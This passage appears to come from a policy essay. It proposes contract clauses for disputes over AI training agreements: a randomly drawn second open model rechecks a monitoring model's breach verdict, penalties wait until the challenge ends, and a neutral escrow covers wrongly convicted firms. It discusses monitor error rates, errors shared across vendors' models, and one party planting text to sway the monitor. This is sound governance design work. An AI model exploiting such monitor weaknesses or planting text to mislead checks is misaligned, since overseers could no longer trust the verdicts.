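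5. **Second model.** A schedule to the contract names three open models, none of them built by A or B. After B files its challenge, numbers that both sides committed to in advance select one at random. It answers the same prompt within seven days.
6. **Result.** If the second model also finds a breach, the verdict stands. If it doesn't, B owes nothing, the record says "unresolved", and B accepts extra checks for 60 days.
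7. **Penalties.** Payment, public announcement and any cap on B's future training wait until the challenge ends. The duty to preserve records starts at once, as does a ban on releasing the disputed model.
8. **Arbitration.** After a confirmed breach, B pays the agreed sum into a neutral account, where it stays until the 12 months are over. Arbitrators can return it if the wrong program ran, a file was altered, A planted text, or the prompt departed from the contract.

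Suppose the verdict arrives on March 1. B can challenge it until March 15, both sides must unlock their deposits by March 22, and the second model's answer is due by March 29. At the chip price used earlier, idling B's cluster for those 28 days would cost about $13.4 million. Because 34% of breach verdicts in the running example are false, idling clusters immediately would waste an average of $4.6 million of innocent companies' money per verdict. The training cap therefore doesn't take effect until this process ends. The release ban applies in the meantime because it costs an innocent B less and stops a guilty one from selling the model.

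The schedule prevents either side from looking for a more favorable model after the verdict. Duddu and He took a similar precaution in their prototype by choosing a monitoring model from a different vendor than the models it supervised. However, models from different companies still share many errors.

With the 60% overlap in errors assumed earlier, about four in five companies in a split are innocent, so a split leads to more checks instead of a payment.

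About a quarter of the confirmed breach verdicts would still be wrong, and the neutral account in item 8 is for the companies that receive those wrong verdicts. English law has a precedent for paying first and arguing later. In *Sara & Hossein v. Blacks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court read a lease as requiring a shop tenant to pay the service charge its landlord had certified, while leaving the tenant free to sue for the money afterwards. That tenant could eventually examine the landlord's accounts, but B has 12 months to find a fault in the certificate or the prompt, or to persuade the arbitrators to have a sealed program search A's deposit for planted text. If both models misread A's records in the same way, B cannot recover its money on any of the four grounds.
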